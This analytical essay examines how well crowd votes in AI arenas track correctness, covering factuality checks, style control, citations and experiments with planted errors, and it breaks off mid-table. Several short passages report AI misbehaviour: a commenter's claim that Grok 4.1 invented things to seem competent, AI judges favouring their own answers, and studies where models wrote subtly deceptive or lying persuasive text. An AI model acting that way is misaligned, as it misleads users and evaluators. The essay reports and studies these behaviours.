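Arena published *Factuality in the Arena* on 14 July 2026. It describes over 2 million claims that AI agents checked. More than 1.3 million came from about 130,000 battles in Text Arena, the company's general chat arena, and over 700,000 came from about 40,000 battles in Search Arena, where models can search the web. Arena had the claims checked to create a new leaderboard, which visitors to the site could switch on. The standard leaderboard still used votes alone.

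**Extracting the claims.** Arena draws battles at random and splits each answer into atomic claims, which each assert only one thing. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and stands in Paris" would become two claims. Arena then keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and verifiable on the web. It would keep a claim about the US president's age or the default setting of a function in PyTorch, a programming library, but not a claim that the president is doing a good job. It also excludes statements about characters in made-up stories, so a model can write fiction without penalty.

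AI agents search the web for evidence on each claim and return a probability that the claim is true. According to its help page, Arena uses several verifiers per claim. It then calibrates the probabilities by comparing them with claims it has already established as true or false, and adjusts them so that, for example, about 80% of claims scored 0.8 are true.

**Labelling the battle.** For each answer, Arena averages the probabilities of all its claims. It then converts the difference between the two averages into a label between 0 and 1:

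$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar p_A - \bar p_B)/T}}$$

A label of 1 is a clear win for answer A, 0.5 is a tie, and 0 is a clear win for B. The constant T, called the temperature, sets how large a difference in average score counts as a clear win. Suppose T is 0.05 and answer A makes four claims with an average score of 0.95. Answer B makes the same four claims plus a fifth that is probably false and scores 0.20, which lowers B's average to 0.80. The difference is 0.15, so the label is 0.95, nearly a clear win for A.

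Arena sets T so that the labels vary as much as human votes do. Human votes are all or nothing except for ties, so many of the labels must also be near 0 or 1. Modest differences in accuracy must therefore count as near-complete wins.

Special rules cover answers that make no checkable claims.

| Checkable claims | Label |
|---|---|
| In both answers | The formula above |
| In one answer, true on the whole | Tie |
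| In one answer, false on the whole | That answer loses |
| In neither | No label, though the human vote still counts |

**Combining labels with votes.** Arena fits a single Bradley–Terry score per model to both kinds of data. It looks for the scores R that minimize a weighted sum of two errors, one for how badly the scores predict votes and one for how badly they predict factuality labels. Leaving out a small technical term that keeps scores from becoming extreme, this is:

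$$L(R) = (1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}}(R) + w\,L_{\text{facts}}(R)$$

The default weight w is 25%. Suppose Arena averages each error over its battles, and model A wins 60% of the votes against model B, a 70-point lead. But B is usually more accurate, and A's factuality labels average 0.3. The combined scores behave as if A had won 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30% = 52.5% of the battles, so its lead shrinks to 17 points. A would lose the lead only if its labels averaged below 0.2.

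Arena believes that a 25% weight is enough to keep inaccurate models off the top of the leaderboard. That may be true when only a few points separate the top models, but 25% is fairly lenient for a model with a 70-point lead.

### What the labels show

Search Arena answers averaged nearly ten checkable claims, compared with five in Text Arena. At least one such claim appeared in 88% of Search Arena battles and 76% of Text Arena battles. About 89% of the claims in Search Arena were true, compared with 87% in Text Arena. Arena found that models were largely factual on mathematical tasks and least factual on legal and government tasks, where few voters would notice a misquoted rule.

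The 76% depends heavily on what counts as a claim. *WildClaims* (2025) searched ordinary chatbot conversations for claims that are worth checking, not just possible to check. With one extraction method, at least 18% of conversations contained one, a deliberately conservative lower bound that assumes no more than one such claim per conversation. Human annotators considered fewer than half of the claims from that method worth checking, so many of Arena's 2 million claims may also be things that no voter would care about.

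If errors were spread at random, with five claims per answer and 87% of them true, about half of answers would contain no false claims (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). In Search Arena, with ten claims per answer, only about 31% would contain none. Errors probably cluster in bad answers, so the real shares of error-free answers are likely to be higher. Even so, voters must often see answers with some false detail.

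When Arena raised the weight on factuality, the models moved as follows:

| Developer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT) and SpaceXAI (Grok) | Up or flat |
| Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) | Down or flat |
| Meta (Muse Spark 1.1) and Baidu (ERNIE 5.1) | Sharply down |
| Most open models | Down, except Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview model from Tencent |

Nearly every developer's preference scores rose over time, but only OpenAI's factuality also improved steadily. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, although it had released newer ones. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was Anthropic's most factual Opus model until Claude Opus 4.8 came out. The Grok 4.1 series was much less factual than Grok 4, and later versions recovered some of the loss. In January 2026, a commenter in the Hacker News discussion complained that Grok 4.1, then third on the leaderboard,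 invented things to appear more competent. All of these models are at least several months old, and most of the developers have newer ones.

Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality rose. The same would happen with almost any second measure that has little to do with votes, even the results of a coin-tossing contest, because models at the top cannot rise further. A fall in a model's score is therefore weaker evidence against it than it looks. The sharp drops for Meta's and Baidu's models, and the rise of some models that were already near the top, are more informative.

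Arena reports a "weak positive correlation" between a model's preference score and its factuality score and calls the two largely orthogonal, meaning that one is a poor predictor of the other. Arena says this is because a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but loses votes, and because a long answer full of facts may win votes while introducing errors.

However, this result is about models, and it does not show how often voters chose the less factual answer in a battle. Two models could be equally accurate but make their errors on different questions. They would then win equally often whether voters always picked the more accurate answer or always picked the less accurate one, so the scores could not show which had happened. Arena could count the disagreements directly, because it has a vote for each of these battles and a factuality label for most of them, but the post does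 not give that number.

### How far to trust the labels

The checkers are AI systems, and Arena does not name the models that run them. Arena argues that models are increasingly better than humans at checking facts. That is probably right for routine claims with a clear source, and no team of people could have checked 2 million claims by hand. But a verifier might accept mistakes that it would make itself. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested AI evaluators on tasks with verifiable answers and found that they still tended to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Arena (2026) reported in September that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do.

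A search agent that looks for evidence is less likely to favor its own company's models than a judge that only picks the answer it prefers. But without knowing which company's model did the checking, an outsider cannot rule out that it raised that company's models in the factuality ranking.

Good calibration also does not show that a checker can tell true claims from false ones. Since 87% of claims are true, a checker that gave every claim a score of 0.87 would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish between them. Arena calls its reference set high-quality but does not report its size, who verified it or the finished system's error rate.

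If the checker misjudged 5% of claims, 40% of text battles with ten claims and 64% of search battles with twenty would contain at least one misjudged claim. Because a single claim can turn a tie into a near-complete win, many individual labels could be wrong. Random mistakes would matter less for the leaderboard, where they average out over thousands of battles, than for an estimate of how often voters choose badly.

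Arena admits that its check is "very pedantic", more so than an average person. Its help page gives the statement that the Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall as an example of incorrect information. The tower has been that height since 2022, when a new antenna added six meters, but many older pages still list 324. A checker that relied on those pages would mark down a correct answer. Either way, no sensible voter would choose between two answers because of a six-meter difference.

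The averaging also gives every claim the same weight, so the label doesn't depend on which claim answers the question. Suppose answer A makes five sound claims, each with a score of 0.95. Answer B gets the main point wrong (0.05) but makes four other claims that score 0.95. B's average is 0.77, and with T at 0.05 the label is 0.97 in A's favor. Adding fifteen true but trivial statements to B raises its average to about 0.91 and lowers the label to 0.71, even though B still gets the main point wrong.

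Answers that say very little also score well. An answer with a single safe claim at 0.99 beats one with ten useful claims that average 0.95, with a label of 0.69. A model that never made a checkable claim would tie with every truthful opponent and beat the others, so it would end up slightly above average for factuality. Arena relies on human votes to penalize such answers. This is reasonable for a model that refuses everything, since voters dislike refusals, but it is less clear that votes would offset the advantage of an answer that is only slightly too vague.

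The labels also cover only errors that a web search can reveal. A search can confirm the default setting of a PyTorch function, but it cannot show whether a new program runs or whether a model applied the right method to the numbers in a visitor's question. According to Arena's help page, the check also excludes a model's false claim that it ran tests. The good results on mathematical tasks may therefore reflect correctly stated theorems and definitions, and are weak evidence that the solutions are right.

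Arena has conflicting interests in this finding. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, and its leaderboard ranks the models of the major AI labs that use it. The finding that votes and accuracy are nearly unrelated does nothing to help a business built on votes, which makes it more believable. But it also supports the case for Arena's new leaderboard. Independent researchers could settle some of these doubts if they had the claims, the verdicts and the votes for a few thousand battles.

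### Putting the audits on one scale

None of the audits reports the wrong-answer win rate, which would be the natural measure for comparing them. Two give figures that can be roughly converted to it. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of an average shortfall of about 8 points to voters' mistakes, and Zhao and colleagues judged 9% of votes wrong. Both figures are shares of all votes, so converting them requires knowing how often exactly one answer was correct.

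| Battles with exactly one correct answer | If 8% of all votes were wrong | If 9% of all votes were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 18% |
| 30% | 27% | 30% |
| 20% | 40% | 45% |

The last two columns show the share of those battles that the wrong answer would have won. They assume that every wrong vote favored a false answer over a true one, which is too harsh, since some were surely lapses of taste or attention. Arena's data suggest that the top row is the upper limit. At five claims per answer, no more than about half of battles should pair an answer containing a false claim with one that has none. If false claims cluster on difficult prompts, both answers will often be wrong, and the actual share of such battles will be lower.

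No such conversion is possible for Surge AI's 52%, because the company has not separated factual errors from differences of opinion.

Arena's 130,000 text battles could give a far better estimate, provided that it also measured how often its labels are wrong. If a share ε of the labels point to the wrong answer, and voters' mistakes are independent of the checker's, then a true wrong-answer win rate W would appear as:

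$$W_{\text{measured}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,W + \varepsilon\,(1-W)$$

If voters choose the false answer 25% of the time (W = 25%) and the checker gets one label in five wrong, voters would appear to choose it 35% of the time. The checker's mistakes would account for the extra ten percentage points.

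## What large vote logs show about style and correctness

Auditors who check answers by hand can cover only a few hundred votes, but researchers with a large vote log can measure features of every answer, such as length, and see which correlate with winning.

*RSI Arena* describes an arena where most of the competitors were models that AI agents had trained. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. The longer answer's share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. These figures do not prove that people like length for its own sake, because the better models may also have written more. A fair test has to account for which models wrote the answers.

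### How style control works

Style control does this by adding style features to the Bradley–Terry model. The formula predicts each vote from the strengths of the two models and from the differences in style between their answers:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, and multiplying them by about 174 converts them to points on Arena's scale. Each z_k measures how far answer A exceeds answer B on one feature, and its coefficient γ_k measures how strongly that difference is associated with A winning. The regression estimates the strengths and coefficients together.

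LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method to Chatbot Arena in August 2024, when LMSYS was the research group that ran the site. It used four features: length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For a feature f, the raw difference is

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

which LMSYS then rescaled so that differences in length and in formatting are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02.

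LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length. If models A and B are equally strong and A's answer is longer by one standard deviation, A's odds of winning are e^0.249, or about 1.28 to 1. A would win 56% of such votes, as if it had a 43-point lead. The style-controlled leaderboard ranks models only by their strength coefficients, β, which is equivalent to predicting which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

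The adjustment moved some well-known models by five or more places. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The model in first place did not change.

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that formatting mattered much less. *RSI Arena* fitted the same four features to two rounds of votes in 2026 and got a different result.

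| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The RSI Arena estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 795 and 1,096 votes. But individual coefficients are unstable even in large samples, because long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text. When LMSYS left length out of its regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056, because they then included some of the effect of length.

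Style control has been the default view of Arena's main leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a version the company tried that counts emoji and rates how positive an answer sounds. In August 2025, the company returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry model, without style control, after noticing that style had different effects there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In May 2026, it used style control's technique to adjust for two other biases in votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into battles. Those voters favored the answer on the left and favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

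### Bold text in 137,000 French votes

The most detailed recent study of style is *What Wins a Vote?*, which analyzes 137,293 decisive votes from the French arena Compar:IA. For each vote, the researchers reconstructed the text the visitor had seen when voting, leaving out anything the models wrote later. They then fit a style-controlled statistical model to 137,113 of the votes, covering 116 AI models.

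Each coefficient is expressed as the change in the odds of winning when one answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other. For bold text the change is +19.0%, so in an otherwise even contest, the answer with more bold text would win 54% of the time. The table shows how this estimate changes depending on which other variables are in the regression.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
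|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

The last column uses only the 127,092 votes that had every measurement. On those votes, the estimate for bold text was +20.4% before the researchers controlled for length and language and +11.0% after, so the smaller sample does not explain the drop.

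Length adds 8.3% to the odds in the full regression. It matters much more among short answers (+44.6%) than among long ones (+6.3%), perhaps because a short answer is more likely to leave out something the visitor wanted. The largest positive estimate, +16.8%, is for the variety of words within each 50-word stretch. Readers can't see this variety at a glance, as they can bold text, and it may reflect substance as much as style, since an answer with more specific information tends to use a wider range of words.

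Together, these features explain only a small part of how people vote. The regression, which includes the models' identities and all thirteen style measures, predicts the winner in 64% of the votes it was fitted to, compared with about 50% for guessing. The rest of how people vote depends on things the regression does not measure, including whether the answers were correct.

### Code, mathematics and longer conversations

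If bold text wins votes mainly because visitors cannot judge the content, it should matter less on prompts where they can. The French data allow some comparisons between types of prompt, but these are rough because the researchers sorted the prompts by keyword, a method they had not validated, and about a third fitted no type.

| Type of prompt | Votes | Change in odds for bold text |
|---|---|---|
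| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7% |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% (interval includes zero) |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | +16.3% (interval includes zero) |

Bold text doesn't affect whether a program runs, so the figure for code probably reflects the explanation around the program, which may be clearer when key points stand out. But a visitor who reads a well-organized explanation without running the program might also assume that the program works.

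The mathematics figure is too uncertain to support either view. If precision depends only on the number of votes, widening the whole-sample interval to account for the smaller number of mathematics votes gives a range of roughly −10% to +50%. Bold text could therefore have no effect in mathematics, or a larger effect than it has for code.

The estimate for bold text is highest for politics and government (+63.7%), law (+43.9%) and health (+36.0%), and lowest for education (+15.0%). Visitors may find answers about law or medicine especially hard to check, so the pattern fits the idea that people rely more on presentation when they know less. However, the smaller subjects have wide margins of error, and the study warns against reading much into the order.

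The clearest contrast is between short and long conversations. Bold text raises an answer's odds of winning by 30.1% when the visitor votes after one question, but by only 7.4% when they vote after two or more. When the regression includes length and language, these figures fall to 15.8% and 3.1%. The effect of word variety differs little between short and long conversations, at 16.2% and 13.7%.

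One possible reason is that a follow-up question gives the visitor more to judge by. The visitor may see a model contradict itself or ignore a correction, which good formatting can't hide. But visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may be more careful, have harder questions or have received two similar answers at first. Only 11.3% of the votes came after a follow-up. The study treats its explanation as a hypothesis, and the data don't show that asking a second question would make a typical visitor less responsive to bold text.

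### Why a log cannot separate bias from quality

Suppose answers with more bold text win 54% of votes against plainer ones. The table gives three ways this could happen in battles where exactly one answer is correct. The figures are invented.

| How people vote | Bolder answer is correct | It wins when correct | It wins when wrong | It wins overall | Wrong-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
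| They weigh correctness and also like bold text | 50% | 74% | 34% | 54% | 30% |
| They weigh correctness and ignore bold text | 60% | 70% | 30% | 54% | 30% |
| They ignore correctness and like bold text | 50% | 54% | 54% | 54% | 50% |

A log without correctness labels contains only the 54%. In the first case, style control removes a real bias and makes the ranking fairer. In the second, bold text accompanies correct answers, as in the earlier argument that style can be a sensible cue, and style control would unfairly lower the scores of models that answer correctly. In the third, voters are no better than chance at picking the correct answer.

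Accounting for which model wrote each answer only partly separates the effect of style from that of quality. In the French data, the estimate for bold text drops from +29.1% to +11.0% when the full regression includes the models' identities, so much of the raw pattern comes from differences between models. But a single model also answers some prompts better than others, and its best answers may be its longest and most organized. LMSYS gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

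*What Wins a Vote?* found that models that used more formatting had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, which fell to 0.46 after style control. This pattern would appear if formatting fooled voters, but also if good models happened to format well, and the study found nothing in its data that settled the question. It recommends an experiment in which an arena randomly shows the same content with or without formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomized trials of this kind.

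The usual style features also leave out tone, such as how confident an answer sounds, and vote logs provide little evidence about its effect on votes. The blog post *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model* (micjm, 2026) found that models an AI rater judged more confident did not score higher in a small coding arena, but it compared only twelve models.

### Citations that do not support the claim

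Citations are a better test of whether voters check, because anyone can open a source and see whether it supports the claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 12,000 Chatbot Arena votes on models that search the web, collected between March and May 2025. Answers with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209).

To test whether the citations had to be good, the researchers had an AI system split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. The system labelled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The researchers then added the number of citations with each label to the Bradley–Terry model.

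| Type of citation | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
| Contradicts the claim | No significant effect |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as relevant ones. This suggests that most voters notice the links but don't open them. Some of the irrelevant citations would have taken effort to catch. Miroyan and colleagues found cases where the answer subtly departed from its source or cited a page on a related subject.

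However, the result does not show that voters chose false answers. A claim can be true even if its citation is irrelevant, and an answer with many citations of any kind may simply cover more of the topic. The AI system must also have mislabelled some citations, which would make the first two coefficients look more alike than they are.

Answers that cited Wikipedia were less likely to win the vote (−0.071), while those that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow were more likely to win (0.073). Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for recent events. If so, voters had good reason to prefer other answers. The coefficient for length was 0.156 on simple factual questions, less than half the 0.334 for all prompts, so people who want a date or a name seem to have less use for a long answer.

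### Charts and statistical errors

A chart is the most visible sign of effort in a data analysis. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena where visitors upload their own data and a task. Two AI agents each analyze the data and write a full report, and the visitor votes for the one they think is better. Over four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes.

With the models and eight other features held equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68, and the same increase in tables multiplied them by 1.58. The numbers of words and pages had no clear association with winning in that comparison.

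The researchers also gave 500 of the pairs to three AI judges. People chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the judges on average. They chose the report with more pages 68.9% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the judges. The judges' explanations emphasized validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions. The judges also had a stronger preference than people for agents that had used more tools.

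In 37 of the 500 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Voters chose the more correct report in 15 of those pairs (40.5%), while the individual judges chose it in 68% to 78%. In one survival analysis, the voter preferred the report with stronger charts. Two of the judges preferred the other because it correctly handled cases whose outcome was still unknown when the data ended and did not treat a non-significant result as proof that two groups were the same. Few people without training in statistics would notice either point.

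Thirty-seven pairs are too few to show that good charts usually beat correct statistics. The 95% interval runs from about 25% to 56%, so people may have been choosing at random. The AI judges also decided which report was more correct, so comparing them with people was bound to favor the judges. And the less correct report's conclusion may still have been right.

Sun and colleagues also let voters give reasons, which few other arenas record. Of the 1,751 votes with reasons, 60.9% included "More complete" and 48.5% included "More accurate". So just over half of these votes did not cite accuracy, and the voters who did cite it may have been wrong about which answer was more accurate.

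### Signs that votes follow substance

Even so, votes on Compar:IA agree fairly well with tests that have known answers. *What Wins a Vote?* compared the ranking from these votes with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. For the 38 models in both, the rank correlation was 0.717 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). The study also compared the ranking with two of the harder tests, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems).

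| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Formatting controlled | Formatting, length and language controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |

Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with each of the study's seven benchmarks, though none of the drops is statistically clear. If formatting mainly misled voters, the correlations should have risen. The safest reading is that controlling for formatting made little difference to how well the ranking tracked ability.

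The adjustment does change the ranks of individual models. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Neither model was among the 38, so the comparison with the Epoch index cannot confirm that the new order is more accurate, though many people would find it more believable.

*RSI Arena* found a similar correlation, 0.73, between its models' ratings and their overall progress on benchmarks. But ratings did not track scores on competition mathematics, with correlations of 0.10 for one contest and −0.30 for another. The model that did best on the first contest, with a score of 67, placed eighth of ten with voters. It had learned to do long hidden reasoning, and in 8.6% of its answers that reasoning reached the length limit and the arena had to ask for a final answer.

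That model may have lost votes for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as short or forced answers. Only 12% of the questions were about mathematics, and probably few were as hard as a contest problem. With ten models, correlations this small could also be due to chance. The result still shows that a model can be much better at mathematics than its rivals without voters rating it highly.

In a more controlled comparison, Miroyan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in Chatbot Arena's general chat against a version of itself that could search the web, and hid the citations so they would not sway voters. Over 544 battles, voters showed no clear preference overall, but they preferred the version with search on factual questions. Since the underlying model was the same, they were probably responding to better information. They may also have been responding to the appearance of better information,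 because the answers based on a search typically gave more exact figures, dates and names, which make an answer more convincing whether or not they are right.

### Correctness as a predictor of votes

A more direct approach is to score each answer for correctness and see whether the score predicts the vote. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* for 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena. Three AI judges scored the answers on twelve attributes, including correctness, completeness, conciseness and grammar. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict votes from the scores and measured how much each attribute contributed to its predictions.

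Correctness was the best predictor with two of the judges and the second best with the third, behind plausibility. Completeness was also among the best predictors. When the three lead authors scored a smaller random sample, the best predictors were completeness, plausibility, arithmetic accuracy and correctness, in that order.

This suggests that the content of a mathematical answer affects votes, but plausibility, which the study defines as sounding right "regardless of truth", predicted votes as well as correctness did. An AI judge's correctness score may also partly measure how convincing an answer looks, because a judge that cannot solve a problem will tend to mark a plausible solution as correct. Votes for convincing but wrong answers would then count as evidence that voters value correctness.

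The strongest models in the data were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the first Claude, all from 2023. Their mistakes in arithmetic and logic were often easy to see. Current models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are probably harder to spot, so correctness may predict votes less well today. Li and colleagues also don't report how often a wrong answer beat a right one, although their scores would allow at least a rough estimate.

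### Stable preferences and harsher voters

People might also get better at judging answers as they gain experience. We can check for this in the log that Chen and colleagues studied, because it contains 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that did not change. If voters learned to notice more errors, the stronger model in each pair should have won a growing share of the decisive votes.

In 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes, with an estimated trend of 0.00 percentage points a month. Over the same period, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.91 points a month. This increase also appeared when the researchers followed individual voters over time, and voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

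So people became harder to please without changing which model they preferred. They may have raised their standards as better models appeared, or read more closely and found more faults in both answers. Closer reading would help the stronger model only if it revealed more faults in the weaker one, and it might also have turned some votes for the stronger model into "both are bad" votes. So the steady share is only weak evidence that voters did not get better at finding errors.

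The stronger model's winning two thirds of the time is even weaker evidence that the voters were right, because Chen and colleagues used the votes themselves to identify the stronger model in each pair. If people consistently preferred one model for its long answers, it would count as the stronger one and still win two thirds of the time.

### How a sound ranking can rest on many wrong votes

Crowd ratings can have a correlation of about 0.7 with benchmarks even though voters often choose wrong answers, because each model's rating averages thousands of votes. Random mistakes shrink the better model's lead without reversing it, so a ranking can be correct even when many of the votes are wrong.

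Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. Then A alone is right in 32% of battles and B alone in 12%. In the other 56%, both are right or both are wrong. Suppose also that voters pick the wrong answer 40% of the time when only one is right, and choose at random otherwise.

| Battle | Share of battles | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 32% | 60% |
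| Only B is right | 12% | 40% |
| Both right or both wrong | 56% | 50% |
| All battles | 100% | 52% |

After 10,000 votes, the ranking would almost certainly put A first, even though voters would have chosen a wrong answer over a right one about 1,760 times. A's lead would be 14 points, compared with 70 if voters never did this.

This is why Compar:IA's agreement with benchmarks is weak evidence about the accuracy of single votes. The models in its ranking differ greatly in ability, and each appeared in about 2,400 battles on average, so random mistakes would change the order only of models with similar ability. The ranking could even be right if no voter checked any answer, as long as the more capable models also wrote the more attractive answers.

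For the same reason, random mistakes probably explain little of the gap between 0.72 and a perfect correlation. The gap more likely comes from lasting differences between what voters like and what benchmarks test. For instance, Arena's factuality labels were only weakly related to votes.

A bias towards one model would not average out, and even a small one could change the ranking. In the 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 43 more points. If length itself sways voters, B could cancel A's 14-point lead by writing answers a third of a standard deviation longer, without getting any more of them right.

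## Experiments with factual answers known to be right or wrong

Vote logs rarely record which answer was correct. In an experiment, researchers can know this in advance by planting errors in the answers or by choosing questions whose answers they already know. They can then count how often people prefer the wrong answer and how often they notice the error.

### Votes on answers with planted errors

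Wu and Aji (2023) ran the experiment that most resembles an arena in *Style Over Substance*. They took 40 questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 write several kinds of answer to each. Some were correct, some had minor errors such as an invented name or a wrong number, and some had about three major errors. Others were accurate but had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited any that lacked the intended errors.

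Then 377 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged 5,280 side-by-side comparisons. They could pick either answer or a tie, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the same comparisons.

Wu and Aji published ratings on the scale that Arena uses, so the same formula converts them into expected vote shares, with a tie counting as half a vote. The table shows the wrong answer's expected share against a correct answer when both are about 100 words long.

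| Errors in the wrong answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor error | 48% | 46% |
| About three minor errors | 42% | 31% |
| About three major errors | 41% | 17% |

The crowd treated major errors almost exactly like minor ones, even though the major errors were blatant. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a supposed combination of flute-playing and yoga.

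The vote model gives a rough estimate of how often each group noticed the major errors. The estimate assumes that people who notice nothing split evenly between answers of equal length (q = 0.5), and that 5% of those who notice the errors still choose the wrong answer (e = 0.05). On these assumptions, the crowd's 41% implies that workers noticed the errors in about 20% of comparisons, and the experts' 17% implies that experts noticed them in about 73%.

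Random clicking would also pull the crowd's figures towards 50%, and some workers probably did click at random. But the same workers' ratings imply that they preferred a correct 100-word answer to a correct 50-word one about two thirds of the time, so their votes were not entirely random. A correct answer lost more votes when it was cut in half than when it was filled with major errors.

Wu and Aji ran a second version that asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, to test whether the workers had missed the errors or had seen them and not minded. On accuracy, the crowd rated short answers with major errors and short correct answers nearly equal, at 955 and 963, so most workers seem to have missed the errors. The experts' figures are less precise than the crowd's because some kinds of answer appeared in only 28 of the experts' 200 comparisons.

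### Wrong answers written to persuade

Nobody had tried to make the case for Floga convincing, but *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested wrong answers that were as persuasive as a model could make them. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum. For each one, a language model wrote a paragraph correcting the misconception and another defending it. The researchers told the model to make the deception in the defense subtle and hard to detect. They then generated 4,096 versions of each defense and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

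Five crowdworkers judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons. The researchers showed them the prompt and the two paragraphs, asked which was better, and told them not to check anything with outside sources.

People tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The paper plots the results for eight levels of difficulty but gives no percentages, so its main finding is the direction of the trend.

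The difficulty scale is also uneven. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by how likely each was to be true according to Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Claude 2 gave 76% of them a probability below 1%. If the eight levels are about equal in size, all the misconceptions it rated at 1% or higher fall in the two hardest levels.

Some claims in the hardest level, such as "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease" and "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic", are arguably not misconceptions. A worker who preferred the paragraph defending one of these has not clearly made a mistake, so the results at this level may overstate how often people fall for a falsehood. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of their statements may be true and recommend a larger dataset with more thorough fact-checking.

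Newer models can also argue persuasively for falsehoods in conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants also rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it.

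Those ratings are a bad sign for arenas, because an answer that seems informative is likely to win votes. But each participant heard only one side, while an arena visitor might have seen a second answer that contradicted the first. The truth also had some advantages that average belief does not show. Arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguments for it.

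### Convincing explanations of a wrong verdict

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people catch a wrong answer and what happens when they see the opposing case. Eighty crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims, half of them true, were true or false. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors had used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

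Each of the five groups of workers received a different kind of help. One group read explanations from ChatGPT that included its verdict on each claim, and those verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table shows how often each group judged the claims correctly.

| What people saw with the claim | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
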